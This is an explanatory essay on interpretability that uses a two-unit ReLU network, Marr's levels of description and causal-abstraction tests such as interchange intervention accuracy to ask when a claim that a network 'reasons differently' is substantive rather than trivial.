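# Trivial and substantive internal change when a neural network's outputs change

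## What has to change inside a network when its outputs change?

A neural network is a program that computes an output from an input through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets most of the numbers in that arithmetic. When a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, begins to give different outputs after further training or under a new prompt, people often explain the difference by an internal change, saying that the model "now reasons differently" or "takes another path" to its answer.

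When a network's output changes, some number in the computation must also have changed, because the same arithmetic on the same numbers gives the same result. This is the trivial claim, and it can be made without examining the network's internals. A substantive claim is a statement about what changed inside that could be false even though the outputs changed. The distinction matters in practice because two models that give the same new answer on one input can give different answers on the next, and the trivial claim doesn't help predict which inputs they will differ on.

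### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show most of what can happen. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs "different" or "same":

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so $y$ is the distance between the two inputs. The output is "different" if $y$ is above 0.5 and "same" otherwise. For the input (2,1), $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0, $y$ is 1, and the output is "different". In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) place two such pairs of units side by side in a larger network and ask what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm.

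The weights of a network are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed while it runs. Here they are the 1s and −1s that multiply the inputs, the two 1s that multiply $h_1$ and $h_2$ before they are added, and the constants, or biases, that each stage adds (zero for both hidden units). The threshold also counts as a weight, because applying it is equivalent to subtracting 0.5 from $y$ and checking whether the result is positive. Activations, here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$, are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. A layer is one stage of the computation, and a hidden layer is a stage between input and output.

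Patching, or an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input, to see what that activation causes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three runs per experiment. In the toy network, run (2,1) and then (2,2), where both hidden units are 0. Then run (2,1) again with $h_1$ overwritten by the 0 from the second run. The output flips to "same". Overwriting $h_2$ instead does nothing, so on this input $h_1$ carries the difference. (Interchange accuracy, a common score, is the share of such replacements whose effect a proposed algorithm predicts correctly.)

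### The same parts in a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it outputs logits, one score for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for describing their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every position in the text, the model holds a long vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions, and a block of ordinary hidden units (an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position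 into logits.

A mechanism is the set of parts that produce a behaviour and the interactions between them. A circuit is a small set of components, such as a few attention heads, that researchers have found to produce a given behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the usual way to test a circuit, which is to overwrite everything outside it with zeros, averages or values from other inputs and see whether the behaviour remains.

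*From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares several ways to change a model's behavior. Prompting changes the input. Steering changes the activations directly while the model runs, often by adding a fixed vector called a steering vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further.

There are several kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's rankings of responses, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no second model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such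 as the solution to a sum. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory in any of these methods by leaving the original weight matrices unchanged and learning a small correction to add to them, which is the product of two thin matrices.

### The trivial claim and its name in philosophy

Write a network as a function $y=f(x;w)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ stands for all the weights and $y$ for the output. To call $f$ a function is to say that each pair of $x$ and $w$ has exactly one $y$. It follows at once that

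$$y'\neq y \;\Rightarrow\; x'\neq x \ \text{ or }\ w'\neq w.$$

Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) is "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The entry's example is a forgery of an El Greco that matches the original molecule for molecule. The two canvases must show the same shapes and colours, because these supervene on the arrangement of molecules. They can still sell for different prices, because a price also depends on who painted the picture.

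A network's outputs supervene on its weights and inputs, which means the outputs can't differ unless the weights or inputs do. The text a chatbot user sees also depends on other things, so it can differ even when the weights and inputs are the same. Supervenience need not run in both directions. In the same encyclopedia entry's example, a washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but not mentally, since neither has a mind. Similarly, networks can differ inside and still behave alike.

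### Different text from the same logits

The same logits can lead to different text. The decoder, the code that picks the next token, divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and usually draws a token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service model with four possible next steps: looking up the order (logit 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the first option has a probability of 0.637 and the second 0.202, so two runs can easily differ even though every weight, activation and logit is the same. The first option's probability falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2 and rises to 0.869 at 0.5, while the logits stay the same. A filter outside the model can also block or replace what the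 decoder has produced.

So for text, the function needs more arguments than $x$ and $w$. In Hydari and Iqbal's version, the text is guaranteed to stay the same only if nothing changes in the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the state of the random-number generator or the numerical environment.

Leaving aside models that route tokens to different sub-networks, a transformer applies the same layers in the same order every time, so variety across runs is no evidence of a hidden selector that picks among "reasoning paths" at random. However, each chosen token joins the context, so once two runs choose different tokens, the model is working on a different $x$ in each. Its activations will then differ between the runs, as the trivial claim requires, although nothing about the model has changed.

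The numerical environment can change a network's answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top token. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Computers round each sum, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and on the server that order depended on how many requests it was processing together. When the top two logits are nearly equal, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. When the researchers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

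The "cannot" in the slogan is therefore mathematically certain for $f$ on paper, but it holds for a server only to the extent that the machine computes the same $f$ each time. The Feynman case is also a clear example of an internal difference that caused a different answer but was nothing like a new line of reasoning.

### An edit at the last step

Suppose someone wants the toy network to output "same" for (2,1). Edit A raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. The distance $y$ is still 1, which is now below the threshold, so the output changes to "same". The edit changes only the threshold and leaves $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ as they were. The claim "its hidden activations changed" would be false here even though the output changed, so it is a substantive claim, though a weak one.

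Language models allow the same kind of edit. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector and that token's row of the unembedding matrix, plus a bias. Raising the bias for escalating the case from 0.1 to 1.3 increases its logit from 1.35 to 2.55, just above the 2.5 for looking up the order. A decoder that picks the top token now selects escalation, though no activation before the logits has changed. Some models use one matrix both to encode input tokens and to compute the logits, so editing that matrix would also disturb the earlier layers. Editing a bias avoids this. The earlier activations stay the same for only one token, because the new token then enters the context.

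### Changed weights, unchanged outputs

Edit C changes a lot inside the toy network without changing any output. It doubles the four weights in the first layer and halves the two in the second. On the input (2,1), the hidden units now give 2 and 0, and $y$ is half of 2, which is 1 as before. The output stays the same on every input because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Swapping the two hidden units along with their weights also leaves every output unchanged.

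*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these weight symmetries, defining them as changes $g$ to the weights with $f(x;g\cdot w)=f(x;w)$ for every input $x$. A layer of $d$ ReLU units has $d$ free scaling factors and $d!$ possible orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). The toy network has two of each, and a layer with thousands of units has an enormous family of symmetries. Transformers also have their own symmetries. As Elhage and colleagues noted, one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing its outputs, provided one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it.

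Internal changes that leave a network's outputs the same can still alter measurements made on it. An attention head sets how much to take from each position by multiplying "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Multiplying the head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ leaves every logit the same. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled trained models in this way, checked that their predictions had not changed, and then ranked the heads by gradient, a measure of how strongly small changes to their weights affect the model's error. Engineers use such rankings to decide which heads they can delete. Across 66 comparisons on language-understanding models, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the most extreme of 14 deletion tests, on a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the two rankings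 differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. The two versions of the model had made identical predictions before the deletions, but afterward one scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about chance.

Activations have the same problem. Researchers often compare networks by tabulating how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built small ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables. They also built networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. These networks have a single hidden layer, and the mismatch grows with the number of units beyond what the function needs. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the version with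 the smallest weights makes the table unique again, so the comparison can still be useful. But a difference in activations alone is weak evidence that the network computes anything different.

### Two edits that agree on one input

Edit B, like Edit A, makes the toy network output "same" for (2,1). It disconnects $x_2$ and compares $x_1$ with the constant 2, so that $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1)$. Since $x_1$ is 2 here, both units and $y$ are 0. After Edit A, the network still computes the distance between its two inputs but compares it with a higher threshold, whereas after Edit B it no longer computes that distance. For (2,5), the network therefore outputs "same" after Edit B but not after Edit A.

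| | Weights changed | $h_1,h_2$ on (2,1) | Output on (2,1) | $h_1,h_2$ on (2,5) | Output on (2,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1, 0 | different | 0, 3 | different |
| Edit A | 1 | 1, 0 | same | 0, 3 | different |
| Edit B | 4 | 0, 0 | same | 0, 0 | same |
| Edit C | 6 | 2, 0 | different | 0, 6 | different |

Ranking the edits by how many weights they alter is misleading, because C alters the most and has no effect on behaviour. The description "it stopped using $x_2$" is more informative. It applies to B but not to A, although both edits flip the output on (2,1), and it predicts that the network will output "same" for (2,1000) after B.

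Edit A is harder to classify. One can describe it as the old procedure with a new setting or as a new rule for what counts as different. The choice depends on whether one is describing what the network computes, the steps it takes or the parts that carry them out, a distinction that goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr. "Something inside changed" is true of all three edits, including the one that changed no output, so that description gives little information about any of them.

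## At which level of description does a changed reasoning path become a claim that could be false?

Marr's *Vision* (1982) argues that understanding a machine that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. People who say that a language model "takes a different reasoning path" rarely say which level they mean, and on some readings the claim follows from the changed output alone.

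### Marr's cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A shopper who returns an item for a refund should have spent nothing on it. According to Marr, these conditions define addition.

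At the algorithmic level, the register needs a way to represent numbers. Arabic numerals make it easy to tell whether a number is a power of 10, and binary numerals make it easy to tell whether it is a power of 2. The register also needs a procedure for adding. This is usually the one taught in schools, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, even though the implementation is completely different.

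Marr described the levels as coupled "only loosely". The hardware influences which algorithm is convenient but leaves a wide choice. Some phenomena therefore need an explanation at only one or two levels. Afterimages, such as the spot people see after staring at a light bulb, are explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of vision.

The toy network with two hidden units fits the same scheme. At the computational level, it decides whether two numbers are more than 0.5 apart. Its algorithm subtracts each number from the other, sets negative results to zero, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A different algorithm for the same function would sort the two numbers and subtract the smaller from the larger. Which hidden unit holds which difference is a matter of implementation.

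He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give an example for language models. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses a matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that a set of neurons encodes the subject's number is implementational.

### Same outputs, different steps

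Cognitive scientists have long had to choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and data structure. In his view, strong equivalence requires the two systems to have the same basic operations.

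Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. Two procedures that fit are

$$T_1:\ (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n$$

$$T_2:\ (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+(2n-n)$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ give the same output for every input, but only a machine running $T_2$ computes $2n$ along the way. The philosopher Flanagan, who devised the example, was inclined to accept either as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer passes through. He therefore calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states follow one another in the same way.

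Edit C, which doubled the toy network's first-layer weights and halved its second-layer weights, passes this test. Each pair $(h_1,h_2)$ in the original corresponds to $(2h_1,2h_2)$ after the edit, and both lead to the same $y$, so the edit changed six weights without changing the algorithm. The sorting procedure fails the test because it reaches the same intermediate state for (2,1) and (1,2), whereas the toy network has 1 in $h_1$ for the first input and 1 in $h_2$ for the second.

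Strong equivalence includes weak equivalence, so if a network's outputs have changed, the old and new networks can't be strongly equivalent, whatever happened inside. The claim "It no longer runs exactly the same procedure" then follows from the changed output alone, and it applies equally to Edit A, which raised one threshold, and Edit B, which disconnected an input.

The comparison becomes informative again if it covers only part of the procedure, such as the steps up to and including $y$. On every input, the network after Edit A passes through the same states as the original in those steps. The network after Edit B passes through different states on some inputs, including some where the final outputs agree. For (4,1), both the original and the network after Edit B output "different", but $y$ is 3 in the original and 2 after the edit.

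### The forward pass as an algorithm

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without some interpretation, only "trivial applications" of Marr's levels to a trained network are possible. The representations are then whatever vectors the network computes, and the algorithm is the forward pass, all the arithmetic from input to output, which anyone can read from the code and weights.

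On that reading, "the model has a new algorithm" can't distinguish one change from another. If the weights are part of the algorithm, every change to a weight makes a new one, including Edit C. If the weights are data that a fixed program reads, fine-tuning never makes a new algorithm, because the program still multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in the same order. In both cases, we can judge the claim without examining what the network learned.

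Some uses of Marr's levels in machine learning describe how a system learns. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply them to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. They treat Q-learning, a method for learning how much reward each action will bring, as the algorithm, and the neural network as part of the implementation. This is a reasonable description of the learning process, but as Davies and Khakzar note, it leaves open what the trained network represents. To describe that, researchers have to say what its activations stand for and which operations act on them. For the toy network, the claim that $y$ stands for the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true of the original and false after Edit B.

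A claim that the model changed can be trivially true at the computational level too. If fine-tuning changes a model's output on the same input, the model now computes a different function, by definition. A description of the new function can be false, such as "it now treats numbers up to 1.5 apart as the same", which is true after Edit A and false after Edit B. But outputs alone can refute such a description, so it isn't a claim about the model's internals.

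Computational descriptions can still predict a lot. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. They attribute this to the model having learned by predicting text, where 30 is probably more common than 29. This explains why GPT-4 makes more errors on 29, but not what steps it uses to count.

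### Three meanings of "reasoning path"

For language models, a reasoning path is often the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. If this text counts as output, saying that the written reasoning changed only repeats the observation that the output changed. A substantive claim would be that the new answer depends on the new steps. One could test this by giving the changed model the old written steps and letting it finish from there. If it still arrives at the new answer, the claim is false. The test makes sense because, as Ku and colleagues note, the written steps are also information on which the model conditions its answer.

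Others use "reasoning path" to mean the causal route, the components through which an input affects the output. Since an ordinary transformer always applies the same layers, "the signal took another route" may only mean that some activations had different values. The claim is substantive only if it specifies a component that the output no longer depends on, or one that it has started to depend on. Patching can then show that the claim is false if the output never depended on that component.

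A reasoning path can also be a sequence of intermediate quantities, like the subject's number in the grammar example. The claim that the sequence of activations changed is trivial. A substantive claim would be that the model used to work out the subject's number but now matches the verb to the nearest noun. After "the keys to the cabinet", the old procedure gives a plural verb and the new one gives a singular verb. If the activations that select the verb still follow "keys" when "cabinet" is changed to "cabinets", that is evidence against the claim.

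Evidence about one of these paths doesn't necessarily apply to the others. For example, a model's written steps can describe a procedure that its activations don't follow.

### A ladder of claims

Pylyshyn noticed a similar ambiguity in the claim that a person "has internalized" the rules of a grammar. It can mean only that the rules together describe the person's behaviour, or it can mean that each rule corresponds to something inside the person. On the second reading, a theory with 30 rules and a theory with 40 describe different systems, even if they predict the same sentences. On the strongest reading, the parts of each rule also correspond to distinct internal properties. Pylyshyn insisted on separating what would make a claim true from the evidence for it. A claim about a language model can therefore be substantive before anyone has the tools to test it, as long as it is clear what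 would make it false.

Claims about internal change can similarly be ranked from least to most informative. The toy network provides an example of each.

| Claim about the edit | What would refute it | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some number changed | Nothing, given the new output | true | true |
| The threshold changed | The threshold is the same before and after | true | false |
| $x_2$ no longer affects the output through $h_2$ | Changing $x_2$ flips the output, and resetting $h_2$ flips it back | false | true |
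| $y$ is no longer the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $y$ equals that distance on every input | false | true |

**Some number changed.** If an engineer compared the two networks and found no difference, she would conclude that she had overlooked something, such as a different input or a rounding error, not that this claim was false.

**A named component changed.** To check this claim, she only has to compare two values. The threshold is still 0.5 after Edit B, so "the threshold changed" is false. When only the prompt differs, the weights are the same, so the claim has to be about a component's activations.

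But a component can change without contributing to the new output. Edit B altered both hidden units. On (2,1), restoring the original weights of $h_1$ alone makes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$ and brings back the old answer, "different". Restoring those of $h_2$ alone makes $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2) = 0$ and leaves the answer as "same". So the claim "The change to $h_2$ caused the new answer on (2,1)" is false, although $h_2$ did change. On (2,5), restoring $h_2$ alone brings back the old answer, and restoring $h_1$ alone does not.

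**The causal route changed.** Comparing (2,2) with (2,5) can test this claim. In the original network, raising $x_2$ from 2 to 5 raises $h_2$ from 0 to 3 and flips the output to "different". Patching $h_2$ back to 0 returns the output to "same". All of this still happens after Edit A, because 3 is also above the new threshold. After Edit B, raising $x_2$ has no effect on either hidden unit, so the route from $x_2$ is gone.

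**The intermediate variables or their order changed.** The claim that $y$ is no longer the distance is true only of Edit B, which changes $y$ from 3 to 0 for (2,5). One such input is enough to show this, but showing that a network always computes the distance requires the formula or a great many inputs.

Claims about the order of steps must be checked against the intermediate steps. The toy network adds $h_1$ and $h_2$ before it applies the threshold. A network that instead compared each unit with the threshold, and output "different" if either was above it, would give the same outputs, because one of the two units is always zero. The claim "The edit moved the comparison before the addition" is false of both A and B, but the outputs alone can't show this.

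Either of the last two rungs can also change without the other. Swapping the two hidden units changes the route, since the effect of raising $x_2$ now passes through the other unit, but the network computes the same quantities. If someone instead doubles the two weights on $x_2$, both inputs still act through the same two units, but $y$ becomes a different quantity, $|x_1-2x_2|$. For (2,1) this is 0, so the output changes to "same", as it did after Edits A and B.

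### Does only a change of algorithm count?

On one view, only a change at the highest level of description is worth calling a change in how a model reasons. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, argues that one can study what is in the mind without knowing where it is in the brain. He compares the mind to a computer running a model of the economy. If the model makes a wrong forecast, people normally look for an economic explanation, and turn to the program or the electronics only in special cases, such as a bug or a power failure.

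The same argument applies fairly directly to networks. Someone who asks whether a model reasons differently usually wants to know what it will do on untested inputs. They can learn this from "It compares $x_1$ with 2 and ignores $x_2$", which covers every input, but not from "Four numbers in the first layer changed", which is also true of the harmless Edit C. Claims about particular units have a further weakness because they can depend on how the network is arranged. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ makes true statements about which one responds when $x_2$ is larger false, although the network solves the problem just as it did before.

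The opposing view is that an implementational claim is substantive once it names a component and a contrast, for example "restoring $h_1$ brings back the old answer on (2,1), and restoring $h_2$ does not". Such a claim could have been false, and one can't infer it from the outputs. The relevant level depends on the question, as Pylyshyn's own example of a calculator shows. Explaining why the printing is faint requires describing electrical and mechanical parts, while explaining why the logarithm of a large number takes longer than that of a small one requires describing the calculator's method.

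People who edit or monitor models often ask about individual parts. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever $h_2$ goes above some value. Swapping the hidden units would make the monitor respond to the wrong inputs, even though the algorithm and all the outputs stay the same. The rankings of attention heads in Kim's deletion tests had the same weakness.

Buller argues that claims about algorithms depend on claims about implementation. Rival algorithms for the same behaviour agree on all outputs, so any evidence for one over another has to concern the states in between. Psychologists study these states indirectly. In a 1966 experiment that Buller discusses, Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Responses took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that people scanned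 the whole list even after finding the digit. Buller argues that such evidence can favour one algorithm only if that algorithm's states correspond to types of brain state in a regular way. Research on mental procedures would therefore have to be combined with research on the brain. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn also asked for independent support, beyond a good fit to behaviour, for both the algorithm and the fixed operations it runs on, since otherwise a theorist can adjust them after the fact to match the observations.

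Buller's argument shows that algorithmic claims depend on evidence about implementation, but not that algorithmic and implementational claims have the same content. A defender of the algorithm-only view can accept the argument and still hold that the activations matter only as evidence for the algorithm's steps.

Claims about named components are clearly substantive if a substantive claim is one that could be false even though the outputs changed. The algorithm-only view needs a stricter standard, under which a claim must predict behaviour on new inputs and must not depend on how the parts are arranged. That standard suits the phrase "reasons differently", but claims that fail it aren't empty. It also doesn't cleanly separate claims about components from claims about the algorithm. "The threshold rose from 0.5 to 1.5" is about a single component, yet it predicts the toy network's output on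 every input, because the rest of the computation is already understood.

### When the two lower levels blur

The dispute assumes that one can distinguish an algorithm from its implementation. Ku and colleagues object that neural networks make this distinction less clear, so an explanation of how they work may include elements from both levels. A technician can replace a transistor in a cash register without changing the rule for carrying digits, but in a network, the weights that carry out the steps also determine what the steps are. The threshold in Edit A, for example, is both a part of the network and a constant in its procedure.

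Researchers therefore classify the same work differently. Ku and colleagues put circuits and patching at the implementational level, including work on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model pick up patterns from its context. Circuit studies are also implementational for He and colleagues, but Davies and Khakzar classify circuit discovery as interpreting algorithms. If only algorithmic changes counted as substantive, whether a newly discovered circuit in a fine-tuned model counted could depend on whose classification one used. The level can also depend on how much of a system one is describing. For Hamrick and Mohamed, DQN's visual network is implementation when the subject is the whole game-playing system, but its architecture is an algorithm when the subject is vision.

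One proposed repair, which Ku and colleagues trace to Newell and Anderson, is to split the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. This helps in comparing a transformer with another type of network, but it helps less with fine-tuning, which usually changes only the weights, where the blurring occurs, and not the architecture.

The unclear boundary between the algorithmic and implementational levels is a bigger problem for the view that only algorithms count, because the other view doesn't need a boundary. Particular claims can usually be tested without assigning them to one level. For example, "The output depends on $h_2$, which holds the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$" mentions both a part and a variable, so it belongs to both levels. Edit B makes this claim false because $h_2$ no longer depends on $x_2$. Swapping the hidden units also makes it false,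 because $h_1$ then holds that amount.

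## How can one test whether a network runs a particular algorithm?

The claim that $h_2$ holds the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ matches one part of a network to one variable. Claiming that a network runs a whole algorithm means claiming that every variable in the algorithm has a matching part, and that these parts affect one another as the variables do. The theory of causal abstraction predicts that, if this is true, patching the part that matches a variable will have the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm.

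### The condition

The first step is to write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A network already has this form, with activations as its variables. The second step is to choose an alignment map. For each variable in the algorithm, the map picks out a group of activations and translates their values into values of the variable. Activations that stand for nothing in the algorithm can be left out. The tester then intervenes on the network, makes the matching intervention on the algorithm, runs both and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues write the condition for a match as

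$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as a patch. The function $\omega$ turns $i$ into the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. For every intervention that $\omega$ covers, patching the network and translating the result must give the same values as running the algorithm with the translated patch. Changing only the input is one such intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also agree when nothing is patched.

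### Two pairs that match in the same way

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm, for inputs of 0 and 1, is

$$B_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad B_2=[x_3=x_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

where square brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. (Engineers call this operation XNOR, so the algorithm is an XNOR of two XNORs.)

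The network has two hidden layers of four ReLU units each. Its first layer consists of two copies of the hidden layer in the toy network:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

Let $p=h_1+h_2$ be the distance within the first pair and $q=h_3+h_4$ the distance within the second. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$. The last layer multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

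$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(|p-q|-0.99p-0.99q)$$

The network's answer is "yes" if $y$ is 0 and "no" if $y$ is positive. If only one pair matches, $|p-q|$ is 1 and $y$ is 0.01. If neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The two negative weights matter when inputs can take more than two values. Without them, the answer would be "no" when one pair differs by 1 and the other by 2, although neither pair matches.

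The alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, which is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they aren't. It assigns $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way, and leaves out the second layer. To test $B_1$, one copies the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on the source input (1,0,0,0) into a run on the base input (0,0,0,1).

| Run | $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ | $y$ | Network | $B_1,B_2$ | Algorithm |
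|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0,0,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Base with the source's $h_1,h_2$ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

The patched run gives "yes" although both ordinary runs gave "no", so the patch didn't just copy the source's answer. It changed one comparison and left the other unchanged, as the algorithm predicts.

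### A second algorithm with the same answers

A rival algorithm gives the same answer on all 16 inputs. It computes $D_1=[x_1=x_2]$, but it also computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from the four inputs and outputs a copy of $D_2$. Changing $D_1$ has no effect because no later step uses it. If the network ran this algorithm, with $D_1$ assigned to $h_1$ and $h_2$, the patched run in the table would output "no". It outputs "yes", which rules out this possibility, as no ordinary run could have done.

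To measure interchange accuracy, or interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in full, the tester repeats this for every pair of inputs. With one source per patch and $n$ inputs, the score is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\big[\,N_{s\to b}=A_{s\to b}\,\big]$$

where $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's answer on base $b$ after a patch from source $s$, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's. The example has 16 × 16 = 256 patches for the first comparison. The original algorithm predicts all of them correctly, so its IIA is 100%. The rival scores 50%, because in half of the patches the source's first pair matches and the base's doesn't, or the reverse, and the network's answer then flips.

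The number of possible patches grows quickly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of this network with three possible shapes per object. That version has 81 inputs, which give 81² patches from one source and 81³ from two. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of the possible patches.

### The test before and after a change

Suppose further training swaps the roles of $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the first layer. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ compare $x_1$ with $x_3$, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ compare $x_2$ with $x_4$. When every input is 0 or 1, all 16 answers stay the same, because under either pairing the answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But on (0,1,0,2), the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

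One explanation is that the network used to compare adjacent inputs and now compares crossed ones. To test it, patch $h_1$ and $h_2$ from (1,1,0,0) into (0,0,0,1). The adjacent algorithm predicts that the answer stays "no", since the first two inputs match in both cases. The crossed algorithm predicts "yes", since $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ in the source. The old network's answer stays "no", and the new network's becomes "yes". Over all 256 patches of the first comparison, the scores are:

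| Algorithm | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent: $x_1$ with $x_2$, $x_3$ with $x_4$ | 100% | 50% |
| Crossed: $x_1$ with $x_3$, $x_2$ with $x_4$ | 50% | 100% |

A network could give the new answer on (0,1,0,2) without showing this pattern. Changing the two weights of −0.99 to −0.3 would also turn that answer into "no" and leave the other 16 answers unchanged. But the adjacent algorithm would still score 100%, so the claim "It now compares different pairs" would be false.

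The test works here because the old and new networks give the same answers on the tested inputs. When base and source are the same input, a patch does nothing, so IIA includes ordinary accuracy. If the new network gave different answers on those inputs, the old algorithm would score lower just for predicting the old ones. In that case, as with strong equivalence, the tester can compare only the earlier steps by giving the old algorithm a new last step that produces the new answers, then checking whether its intermediate variables still pass.

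The test must also use the same kind of map for both networks, here one that checks whether two units are equal. If the new network is allowed a freer map, an algorithm might pass on it that would also have passed on the old network with that map. With no restriction on the map, almost any algorithm can pass on almost any network. In this small case, the crossed algorithm fails on the old network with any map on the first layer. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both leave all four hidden units at 0, so patches from them have identical effects, but the crossed algorithm predicts different effects.

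Training can raise a network's IIA substantially while its answers stay correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. It answered all four inputs correctly, but its IIA was only 81.25%. One training update on its outputs under patching raised this to 100%, and all four answers remained correct.

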